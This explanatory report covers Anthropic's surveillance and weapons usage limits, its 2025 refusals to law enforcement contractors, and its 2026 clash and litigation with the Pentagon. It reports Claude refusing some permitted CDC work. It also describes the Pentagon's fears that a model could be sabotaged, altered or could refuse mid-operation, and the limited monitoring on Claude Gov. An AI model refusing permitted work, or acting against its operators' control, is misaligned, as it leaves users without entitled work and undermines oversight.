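# Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons uses, and its dispute with the US government

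## What do Anthropic's rules forbid, and which law enforcement uses did it refuse in 2025?

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company that seven former OpenAI employees started in 2021. Its main product is Claude, a family of large language models, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of text and can answer questions, analyze documents, write software and, with access to other tools, carry out tasks with little supervision. Everyone who uses Claude, directly or through another company's product, accepts Anthropic's Usage Policy, the part of its terms of service that lists prohibited uses. Anthropic has had two conflicts with the US government over the policy's limits on surveillance and weapons. One was with federal law enforcement and the White House in September 2025. The other was with the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which in March 2026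 designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers national security systems.

The two conflicts were about different rules. Anthropic's broad public Usage Policy restricted contractors working for the police agencies. The Pentagon had its own, much looser terms, and by the end it was disputing only two restrictions with Anthropic.

### The surveillance and weapons clauses

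The version of the policy in force during the first conflict took effect on September 15, 2025. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* quoted three clauses from its section on "Criminal Justice, Censorship, Surveillance, or Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes". Customers could not use Claude to "make determinations on criminal justice applications", to pick out content for a government to censor, or to "target or track a person's physical location, emotional state, or communication without their consent".

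The tracking clause matters most to police. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from June 2024, already had it in the same words, with facial recognition, predictive policing and "battlefield management applications" as examples. The 2024 text also banned every official law enforcement application at local, state or national level, with exceptions. Police could use Claude for back-office work such as training, call centers, accounting and summarizing documents, and to analyze data to find missing persons.

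Anthropic dropped that structure in 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (August 2025) explained that the exceptions had sometimes made it hard to tell which uses were allowed, and said the new wording was clearer but did not change what customers could do. The policy still prohibited surveillance, tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring, and still allowed "appropriate back-office and analytical use cases."

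ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), a record kept by a site that tracks companies' terms, preserves most of the weapons clause as it stood in spring 2026. The clause barred customers from using Claude to make high-yield explosives or biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, to work on "weaponization and delivery processes", or to get around regulatory controls to acquire weapons. A ConductAtlas excerpt of the same clause adds a ban on producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons of any kind. These bans apply whether or not a human gives the order to fire, so a customer on the public terms could not use Claude to design an ordinary rifle or a drone that picks its own targets.

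Anthropic has since rewritten both sets of clauses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* dates the new version to November 12, 2026. Anthropic's current *Usage Policy* extends the tracking ban to a person's property, movements, online activities and associations. The ban applies to "analysis of previously collected data" as well as live monitoring, and its examples now include "monitoring in law enforcement investigations". Customers may not use Claude to make or suggest decisions to investigate, charge or arrest someone. The weapons section now covers software for targeting and fire control, and the mounting of weapons on drones or other unmanned platforms.

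New exceptions also let police and courts use Claude for legal research and analysis, and let anyone run aggregated or anonymized analysis, as long as the work doesn't serve a banned purpose. Anthropic also added that its prohibitions do not exclude any industry as a whole. The new text is easier for a police department to apply than the old one, and probably stricter.

### Different terms for government customers

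Both the 2024 and the 2026 texts let Anthropic write separate contracts for "certain governmental customers", with restrictions fitted to the customer's mission and legal powers. Anthropic must judge the contract and its safeguards adequate to contain the harms, which leaves the company a good deal of discretion.

Anthropic used this discretion in mid-2024, when *Expanding access to Claude for government* announced exceptions allowing a few selected agencies to use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence. The company's examples were combating human trafficking, spotting covert influence or sabotage campaigns, and giving early warning of military activity. It kept its bans on censorship, disinformation, malicious cyber operations, and the design or use of weapons.

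Anthropic then introduced Claude Gov, a set of Claude models built for US national security customers. The Pentagon has used them since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its lawsuit against the government, describes the models as better at handling classified information, more skilled in critical languages and more capable of analyzing cybersecurity data. It also describes them as less likely to refuse requests that the civilian Claude would turn down, such as work on classified documents, military operations or threat analysis.

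By January 2026 the terms were much looser than in 2024. The policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Two restrictions remained in place throughout: no mass surveillance of Americans, and no lethal autonomous warfare, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

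Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon are much narrower than its public rules. The public policy forbids tracking any individual without consent, while the Pentagon restriction covers only mass surveillance of Americans. Public customers may not do any weapons work, but the Pentagon restrictions don't cover partly autonomous weapons, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called vital to defense in a February 2026 statement. To illustrate what the company meant by mass surveillance, he wrote that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI could assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

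Anthropic argued in its complaint that the text of its Usage Policy "has always prohibited" both uses. This is Anthropic's own reading as a party to the case. Neither use appears by name in the published texts of 2024 or 2026, and the claim holds only because the broader bans on tracking and weapons cover both.

### How Anthropic enforces the limits

How strictly a rule binds a customer depends on which version of Claude the customer runs. The court's order of August 27, 2026 gives the clearest account, again based on undisputed facts.

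The commercial Claude has three layers of protection. First, Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions more reliably, which developers call alignment. Second, software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Third, customers agree to follow the Usage Policy, and on its public services Anthropic can respond to a violation with a warning, slower or limited service, or loss of the account.

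Monitoring is much weaker on Claude Gov. A program records a risk score for each prompt, but it cannot block anything or change how the model behaves, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the Pentagon's prompts. Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after handing it over, and the model does not change by itself. Updating it requires training a whole new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud providers test before anyone uses it in operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore described the usage policy for Pentagon work as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce. These facts later became strong evidence against the government's claim that Anthropic could sabotage its own product.

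Anthropic trains Claude Gov before delivery, so training still shapes the model, and "less prone to refuse" means it may still refuse some requests. Refusals can affect an agency's work, as they did in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the general commercial model instead of Claude Gov. The model refused some of the CDC's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to adapt the service. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent. Someone at the CDC could notice and report the refusals, but if the Pentagon used Claude Gov in breach of one of the two restrictions and the model complied, Anthropic would have to learn of it from somebody else.

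When a supplier cannot check whether customers follow its contract, the contract mainly restrains those who take the terms seriously enough to ask before they act. The first conflict began with such a question.

### The refusals of September 2025

Contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies asked to use Anthropic's tools for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens, and Anthropic declined to make an exception. Albergotti (2025) first reported this in *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use*, published on the news site Semafor on September 17, two days after the reworded policy took effect. The article cited two senior Trump administration officials who spoke on condition of anonymity. Anthropic declined to comment.

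The account therefore comes from one side. Albergotti did not name the contractors, say how many there were or describe their tasks in detail. According to the article, Anthropic limited the use of Claude by the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) because they conduct surveillance. The policy restricted only certain uses and still allowed these agencies to use Claude for back-office work. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told Gizmodo that agencies were using Claude for national security purposes, including cybersecurity, and that the policy restricted uses related to domestic surveillance. An Anthropic representative added that Claude was available across the intelligence community.

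The refusals hurt because some contractors had no alternative. The officials told Albergotti that in some cases Claude, which agencies could use through Amazon's GovCloud service, was the only top-tier model cleared for top-secret work. Other evidence makes this plausible. Anthropic's own Top Secret facility clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the court's order, so a rival could not have replaced it quickly. As late as March 2026, Anthropic cited press reports that Claude was the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems. Price was not an obstacle, because Anthropic had agreed to supply government agencies for a $1 fee.

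The officials worried that Anthropic was enforcing its policy selectively, based on politics, and objected that its terms were vague enough for the company to interpret as broadly as it liked. One official said Anthropic's position amounted to a moral judgment about how law enforcement agencies do their jobs.

The evidence that Anthropic enforced its rules selectively is weak. The tracking clause was in its policy by June 2024, while Joe Biden was president, and Albergotti noted that the company's position had long been in effect. Anthropic could still have applied the rule unevenly, since it grants exceptions at its own discretion. But to support the charge, the officials would have needed to show that Anthropic granted a comparable request to an earlier administration or a friendlier agency, and Albergotti's article contains no such case.

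The complaint that Anthropic was making a moral judgment is largely true. Its February 2026 statement called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", which is a moral claim. Whether a software company should make such judgments about a government customer is a separate question. Gizmodo replied to the official that the matter was legal as well as moral, because police have conducted surveillance without warrants before and a supplier has reason to protect itself.

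### Was the wording vague?

Albergotti compared Anthropic's policy with OpenAI's, which at the time prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals". He took that phrase to imply that police could monitor people lawfully, and noted that other developers often gave more specific examples and exceptions for law enforcement. He wrote that Anthropic's policy did not define "domestic surveillance" in a law enforcement context.

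Suppose a judge signs a warrant that lets the FBI track a suspect's phone, and a contractor wants an AI model to sort the location data as it comes in. The warrant presumably makes the monitoring authorized under OpenAI's wording, so OpenAI's ban does not apply. Anthropic's ban still applies, because its wording requires consent and the suspect has not given it.

Anthropic's rule is the clearer of the two in this central case, because "without their consent" leaves very little open to interpretation, while "unauthorized" doesn't specify whether the authorization must come from a court, a statute, or perhaps just the agency's own lawyers. The officials disliked the rule's breadth here, since hardly any police surveillance happens with the target's consent.

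They had a stronger case on borderline uses. A rule against "Prohibited Law Enforcement Purposes" is circular. In its August 2025 post, Anthropic promised to keep supporting "appropriate" analytical uses but didn't define the word, and the rewrite had just removed the list of exceptions that would have helped an agency tell whether its use was allowed. For example, a contractor might want Claude to summarize a case file full of old phone records. Under the 2024 text, that could count either as document summarization, which was a permitted back-office use, or as tracking a person's communications. The 2025 wording did not make the answer any clearer.

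Anthropic published some examples in its help center, but they made the rules even less clear. *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, its guidance on models that act for a user, banned monitoring people's online activities or movements "without notification or consent". Under that wording, notifying people might be enough, which is a looser test than consent. Another phrase, about uses that "violate or impair the liberty" of natural persons, qualified the exception for missing persons in 2024 and describes a class of banned law enforcement applications in the 2026 policy. Read literally, it would cover help with any arrest.

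So the complaint was about half right, and the November 2026 revision supports this. In it, Anthropic clarified its rules on previously collected data and on monitoring during investigations, which the older wording had left open to interpretation, and decided both points against the police.

### Sacks and Amodei, October 2025

A month after the Semafor report, the quarrel between Anthropic and the White House became public, but over a different subject. In mid-October, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic on X of a "regulatory capture" strategy, meaning that it was stirring up fear of AI to get rules that would suit it and burden smaller competitors. He also blamed the company for a rush of state AI legislation. Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, on why people should be both afraid of AI and hopeful about it.

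Amodei replied on October 21 with a statement on "Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership", which Anthropic later cited in its complaint. He pointed to the company's government work, including a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and defended its record on regulation, which was the real subject of the exchange. Anthropic had opposed a proposed federal law that would have stopped states from regulating AI, a clash Albergotti had mentioned in September. It had also backed an AI safety bill in California, and Gizmodo reported that it was the only major AI company to do so.

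Sacks's accusation did not concern the FBI, ICE or the terms on which contractors could use Claude, and it does not support the officials' claim that Anthropic enforced those terms politically. But both disputes added to a suspicion within the administration that Anthropic's talk of safety was a cover for politics. That same fall, the Pentagon began pressing Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with an "all lawful uses" clause.

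## Why did the talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon fail?

In July 2025, months before the Pentagon made this demand, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the armed forces. Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed agreements of the same size that month. Anthropic's terms for Pentagon work already contained the two restrictions, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon did not treat them as a security risk at the time.

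### The July 2025 agreement

The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four companies agreed to build tools for uses including "warfighting," automated decision-making, logistics and military intelligence. Their engineers and policy experts would also join the Pentagon in simulations, brief it on what their models could do, and forecast the dangers of their own products. The Pentagon could share test data and brief the companies on missions and threats.

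Amodei's later warning that Claude was not fit for certain military uses was the kind of advice the Pentagon had contracted for, though the Pentagon was not obliged to follow it.

Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI in war, told The Intercept that the papers cast doubt on the companies' supposed limits, because the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" long before they publicly defended their red lines. This is only partly fair to Anthropic, because its restrictions were older than the agreement and "autonomous systems" can include much besides weapons that choose their own targets, such as unmanned supply vehicles. But Anthropic had clearly agreed to help the military fight, and its two restrictions still let Claude do most of that work.

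### The "all lawful uses" demand

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a portal that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions and kept two. The Intercept describes the deal that collapsed as one for classified networks, but the dispute over that deal concerned the same restrictions.

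On January 9, 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth turned the demand into a general rule. In a memo with a section titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Any exception for Anthropic would now go against department-wide policy. It would also set Anthropic apart from OpenAI, Google and xAI, which had all agreed to let the Pentagon use their tools in any "lawful" scenario, according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

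The talks continued anyway. From December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move off Claude if it decided Anthropic was the wrong supplier.

### Anthropic's reasons

Amodei defended the restriction on surveillance by arguing that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Anthropic also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user had intended. The company restricted Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because it believed, from its training and testing, that Claude could not yet do the job reliably, and a mistake could have grave consequences.

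The reliability argument is the easier one for a military to accept. A developer is well placed to know how reliable its model is, the Pentagon can test the claim, and the objection no longer applies once a model is reliable enough. The legal argument about surveillance would apply even to a flawless model. It implies that Congress has left a gap in the law and that a supplier will fill it by contract until Congress does. Officials could reasonably answer that filling gaps in the law isn't a supplier's job.

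Amodei assured Michael in a January 15 email that the proposals came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail, "not second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise. But Anthropic also had moral reasons for its limits. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and Anthropic held that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Anyone at the Pentagon who read both the email and the essay had grounds to suspect that better test results would not persuade Anthropic to drop the limits.

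### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's main objection was to what Hegseth called a veto. Michael's best evidence of a veto comes from a meeting on December 4, 2025. In a declaration for the lawsuit, he said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. The district court read this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander would see it differently. Suppose a swarm of drones is approaching a base, and the only software fast enough to stop it must pick its own targets. If Claude were part of that software, the commander would have to call Anthropic and wait for permission. In an internal memo, Michael described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

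The district court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy itself. Because the policy was only a contractual limit, a commander who ignored it would have faced a contract dispute later, but the software would have kept running. This addresses the practical fear of losing the software during an operation, but not the objection in principle, because a department that intends to keep its contracts is bound by the policy even if nobody monitors its compliance.

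Michael also feared that a model might fail during a mission. He wrote in March that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during operations, and that the model could "drift" as Anthropic added new data. Most of this cannot happen, because Anthropic has no access to models after it delivers them. But Claude could still refuse an instruction because of its training, as it did at the CDC. The Pentagon's own tests should catch many such refusals, though perhaps not one that comes up only in combat.

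In public, Michael argued that the restrictions were unnecessary. He told CBS News on February 26 that federal law and Pentagon policy already barred using AI for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. He added, "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing." The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Pentagon also denied planning to use Claude for either purpose.

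Even if all of this was true, Anthropic still had a case for putting the limits in the contract, because the Pentagon can change its own policies alone but needs the other party's agreement to change a contract. If the law already ruled out both uses, a promise to avoid them would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice. But it would have meant giving up the principle that suppliers don't set conditions, which Hegseth had just made a rule for every AI contract.

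### The press and the Maduro raid

By January the dispute was in the newspapers. Reporters quoted Hegseth saying that the Pentagon would not "employ AI models that won't allow you to fight wars", and Amodei discussed surveillance and autonomous weapons in a *New York Times* interview on February 12. Both sides were talking to the press, and Amodei and Michael each complained in their emails about the "noise". Michael nevertheless listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among his reasons for calling the company a security risk.

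Michael gave another reason for the failure. He said that Anthropic's leadership had questioned the use of its technology during active military operations, and that its existing contract clearly permitted this use. He was probably referring to the January 2026 raid in which US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The news site Axios reported in February that the military had used Claude in the raid. Michael later specified that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made the comment to a company that supplies the Pentagon with operational software.

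Anthropic says it had no objection. The government does not dispute that Amodei told the Pentagon this before the events of February 27. In his public statement of February 26, he wrote that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations. The district court, which does not name the operation, noted that the record does not show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the task, law and morality, or something else. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic had done to stop the use.

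The two accounts could both be true, since an executive may well have asked a pointed question even though the company had no complaint. Asking a partner was one of the few ways Anthropic could find out whether the Pentagon was keeping to the terms. But an official who already suspected the company of wanting a veto could easily have taken the question as an attempt to use one.

### The last week

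On Tuesday, February 24, Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. Heck's account of the meeting is undisputed. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He did not say Claude was unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday to accept "all lawful uses".

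Hegseth attached two threats to the deadline. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to declare Anthropic essential and make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first would mean that Claude was too dangerous to keep in military systems, while the second would force Anthropic to supply it for them. They make more sense as bargaining positions, since a customer that depends on an unwilling supplier can try to force it to deliver or find a replacement, and the Pentagon was considering both.

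On Thursday, February 26, Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" grant the access the Pentagon wanted. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses of AI could undermine democratic values or were beyond what the technology could do safely.

At 3:47 p.m. on Friday, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that were using it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", while Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic said that evening that it would challenge any designation in court.

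When Hegseth posted, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal, according to a source cited in Axios's *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). The source said the deal would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including location records, browsing histories and financial information bought from data brokers.

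This account comes from one anonymous source, who may have favored Anthropic. But it fits the rest of the evidence and would explain how both sides could sincerely say they opposed mass surveillance. The day before, Amodei had given purchased data as his example of what the law fails to prevent. If Michael counted only illegal monitoring as mass surveillance, he could say that the law already prohibited it and still want to analyze data the government had lawfully bought. Anthropic saw that analysis as the main danger, and an "all lawful uses" clause would have allowed it.

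The Pentagon prepared the paperwork for the supply chain risk designation after announcing it. Michael's four-page memo setting out the risk is dated Monday, March 2, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before that day. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft: "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the designation letter the same day.

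Two days before that email, Michael had called Anthropic "hostile" and the risk "unacceptable", which the district court found difficult to reconcile with the email. A more charitable reading is that Michael believed a signed contract would remove the risk, because his memo said the risk had grown partly because Anthropic insisted on its terms. That reasoning might work for a supplier whose conditions get in the way, but it works badly for one that might sabotage its own product, because a saboteur would also sign the contract.

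On March 5 the Pentagon announced that it had informed Anthropic of the designation, "effective immediately", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Trump told Politico that he had fired Anthropic "like dogs". In an April order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington wrote that the impetus for the break was Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses by contract. The courts would differ on whether that refusal or Anthropic's public criticism explains the severity of the response.

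### Replacing Claude

Civilian agencies began cutting off Anthropic within hours of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department officials passed on instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and others followed the next week, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

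On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems, and extended the ban to defense contractors' work for the department. The Pentagon also canceled its contracts with Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of the appeals case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

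In the meantime, US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification", according to a March *Wall Street Journal* report cited by The Intercept. Hegseth's order allowed this during the phase-out. When Bloomberg later asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he said he did not know, but that such a use would not have violated Anthropic's red lines. Anthropic's ban on lethal autonomous warfare does not apply when a human makes the decision to attack.

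The Pentagon found other suppliers quickly. xAI won approval for classified work in the last week of February, the second company to do so, after Anthropic. OpenAI reportedly completed its own deal for classified networks on February 27, the day of the two orders, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "definitely rushed". Google also reached an agreement. On August 31, the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, its unclassified portal, which already offered Google's Gemini, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026).

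Moving the military's existing work took longer than the Pentagon's 180-day deadline, which passed on September 1. On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir runs for military intelligence and targeting, had looked like the hardest part to move, but it had switched months earlier. The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products.

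Michael concluded from the episode that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because the leading developer can change from month to month. That lesson holds whoever was right about the contract. He also said that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster, though he is hardly a neutral judge. One official, speaking anonymously, told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription could replace four hours on government systems, but said this was largely because GenAI.mil doesn't let users do things such as build agents or connect the models to their email.

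The ban now has little effect outside the Pentagon. In April, Amodei held talks with senior White House officials about Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. Anthropic called the talks productive, and news reports said NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun to deploy the model. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude in May and July, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026), and the Energy Department's top technology official said that "everybody wants" it. The district court ruled the government-wide ban unlawful in August.

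Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on September 2 that Anthropic and the government were "in tune together". Michael posted the next day that the company was still designated a supply chain risk. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic has remained in force since the appeals court's ruling of September 25. Simona Grossi, a law professor who filed a brief supporting Anthropic, told FedScoop that such mixed messages may lead other companies to avoid Anthropic for fear of becoming the administration's next target.

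## Was the government entitled to exclude Anthropic?

Two federal courts have given opposite answers. In August 2026 a district judge in California struck down Hegseth's designation of Anthropic as a security risk under one statute, and barred agencies from carrying out Trump's government-wide ban. A month later a divided appeals court in Washington upheld his designation under another statute. Both courts accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own suppliers, so it could have stopped buying from Anthropic. They disagreed about whether it could also designate the company a security risk, which keeps Anthropic out of subcontracts as well as contracts and harms its reputation with other customers.

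### Two statutes, two courts

The older statute, Section 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the Pentagon's 2012 instructions for applying it described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The 2018 supply chain act covers more products and, as written, more people.

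| | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| What the statute protects | national security systems | covered information technology and the data on it |
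| Notice to the supplier | the statute requires none | required beforehand, unless an urgent security interest justifies a delay |
| Who reviews the decision | federal district courts | only the federal appeals court in Washington |

Both statutes require the Pentagon to find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. For both designations, the Pentagon relied on the memo that Michael wrote after Hegseth announced the result. Michael argued that Anthropic's "unreasonably restrictive terms" gave the company an "operational veto", and that this met the definition in Section 3252.

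Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Hickey explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (2026) that a supplier excluded under the 2018 act has 60 days to petition the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the government's other actions in California: the Section 3252 designation, Trump's order to all agencies, and Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing any business with the company.

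### The California judgment

On March 26 Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, an order that stopped the government from enforcing these measures while the case went on. She found them probably unlawful but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude by ordinary means. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without holding a trial, as a judge may when the parties do not genuinely dispute any fact that matters.

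Lin first considered the free speech claim. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If it did, the government could win only by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech. The government's lawyers argued that contract bargaining isn't protected speech, and that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the "all lawful uses" clause in silence.

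The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected both arguments. Judge Lin held that limits on government use of AI are a matter of public concern even when they come up in contract talks. She relied largely on the officials' words to assess their motive. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had complained in his memo that the company "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The two restrictions had been in place for two years without trouble. Nobody at the Pentagon raised a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the newspapers, and the sanctions came the day after Amodei's public refusal.

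Some of this evidence is weaker than Lin suggested. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which she read as a complaint about public pressure. But in the same sentence, Trump also accused the company of forcing the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which is a complaint about the contract.

The government further weakened its case in a court filing, where its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon feared Anthropic might secretly alter a future model "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". If so, Anthropic could not have removed that fear by accepting the clause it had refused, and its refusal can't be the whole explanation for the designation.

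Lin also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. She drew on a D.C. Circuit ruling from nine days earlier in favor of Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker that the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military company". At a hearing, Anthropic could have answered Michael's main fear, that it might disable Claude in the middle of an operation, before he based a designation on it. By the summer the government had stopped defending that claim.

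Lin read Section 3252 as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on a contract term. The government replied that a supplier this hostile might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way. Lin found no evidence for this, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, meaning one whose inner workings are hard to inspect. She reasoned that if stubborn bargaining could turn a supplier into an adversary, the definition would no longer limit the Secretary.

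The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute requires a discussion of less intrusive measures, but the six identical letters Hegseth sent to congressional committees contained none. The Pentagon's regulations call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating against Anthropic. His reasons then changed. On March 17 he told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation, but a week later he described only the risk from model updates. Lin concluded that the designation was arbitrary and that the stated reasons looked like a pretext.

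The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. It conceded that no statute authorized the ban and asked Lin to assume that Hegseth had not meant what he wrote, but she refused. Law firms had already warned clients that it might be best to reconsider their ties with the company.

Anthropic lost outright on one claim, that Trump had no power under the Constitution or any statute to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin held that a few passing references to procurement laws did not prove this, so her ruling against the government-wide ban rests on retaliation and the lack of a hearing. A president who imposed the same ban after a hearing, and without insulting the company, would have a better chance in court.

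### The Washington ruling

The D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon's needs more weight from the start. On April 8, a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. But they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war, in a passage quoted in Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*. The order applied only while the case was pending.

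The same panel upheld the designation on September 25 by two votes to one, in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. Much of the opinion depends on the meaning of "manipulate". According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, Katsas took the word to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and took "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to turn down certain tasks, and denies the Pentagon a function when the model turns them down.

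On this reading, the definition does not require bad motives. Katsas accepted that Anthropic acts "with noble intentions" but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The statute's text gives him some support, because Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where it had written "an adversary" in 2010, and "maliciously" modifies only one of the listed acts.

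Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Anthropic's conduct did not fit the definition. "Otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so she read it as covering only intentionally subversive, deceptive acts. She thought the legislative history showed that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors". Anthropic had openly told the Pentagon what it would not permit. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) likewise criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to a different kind of threat.

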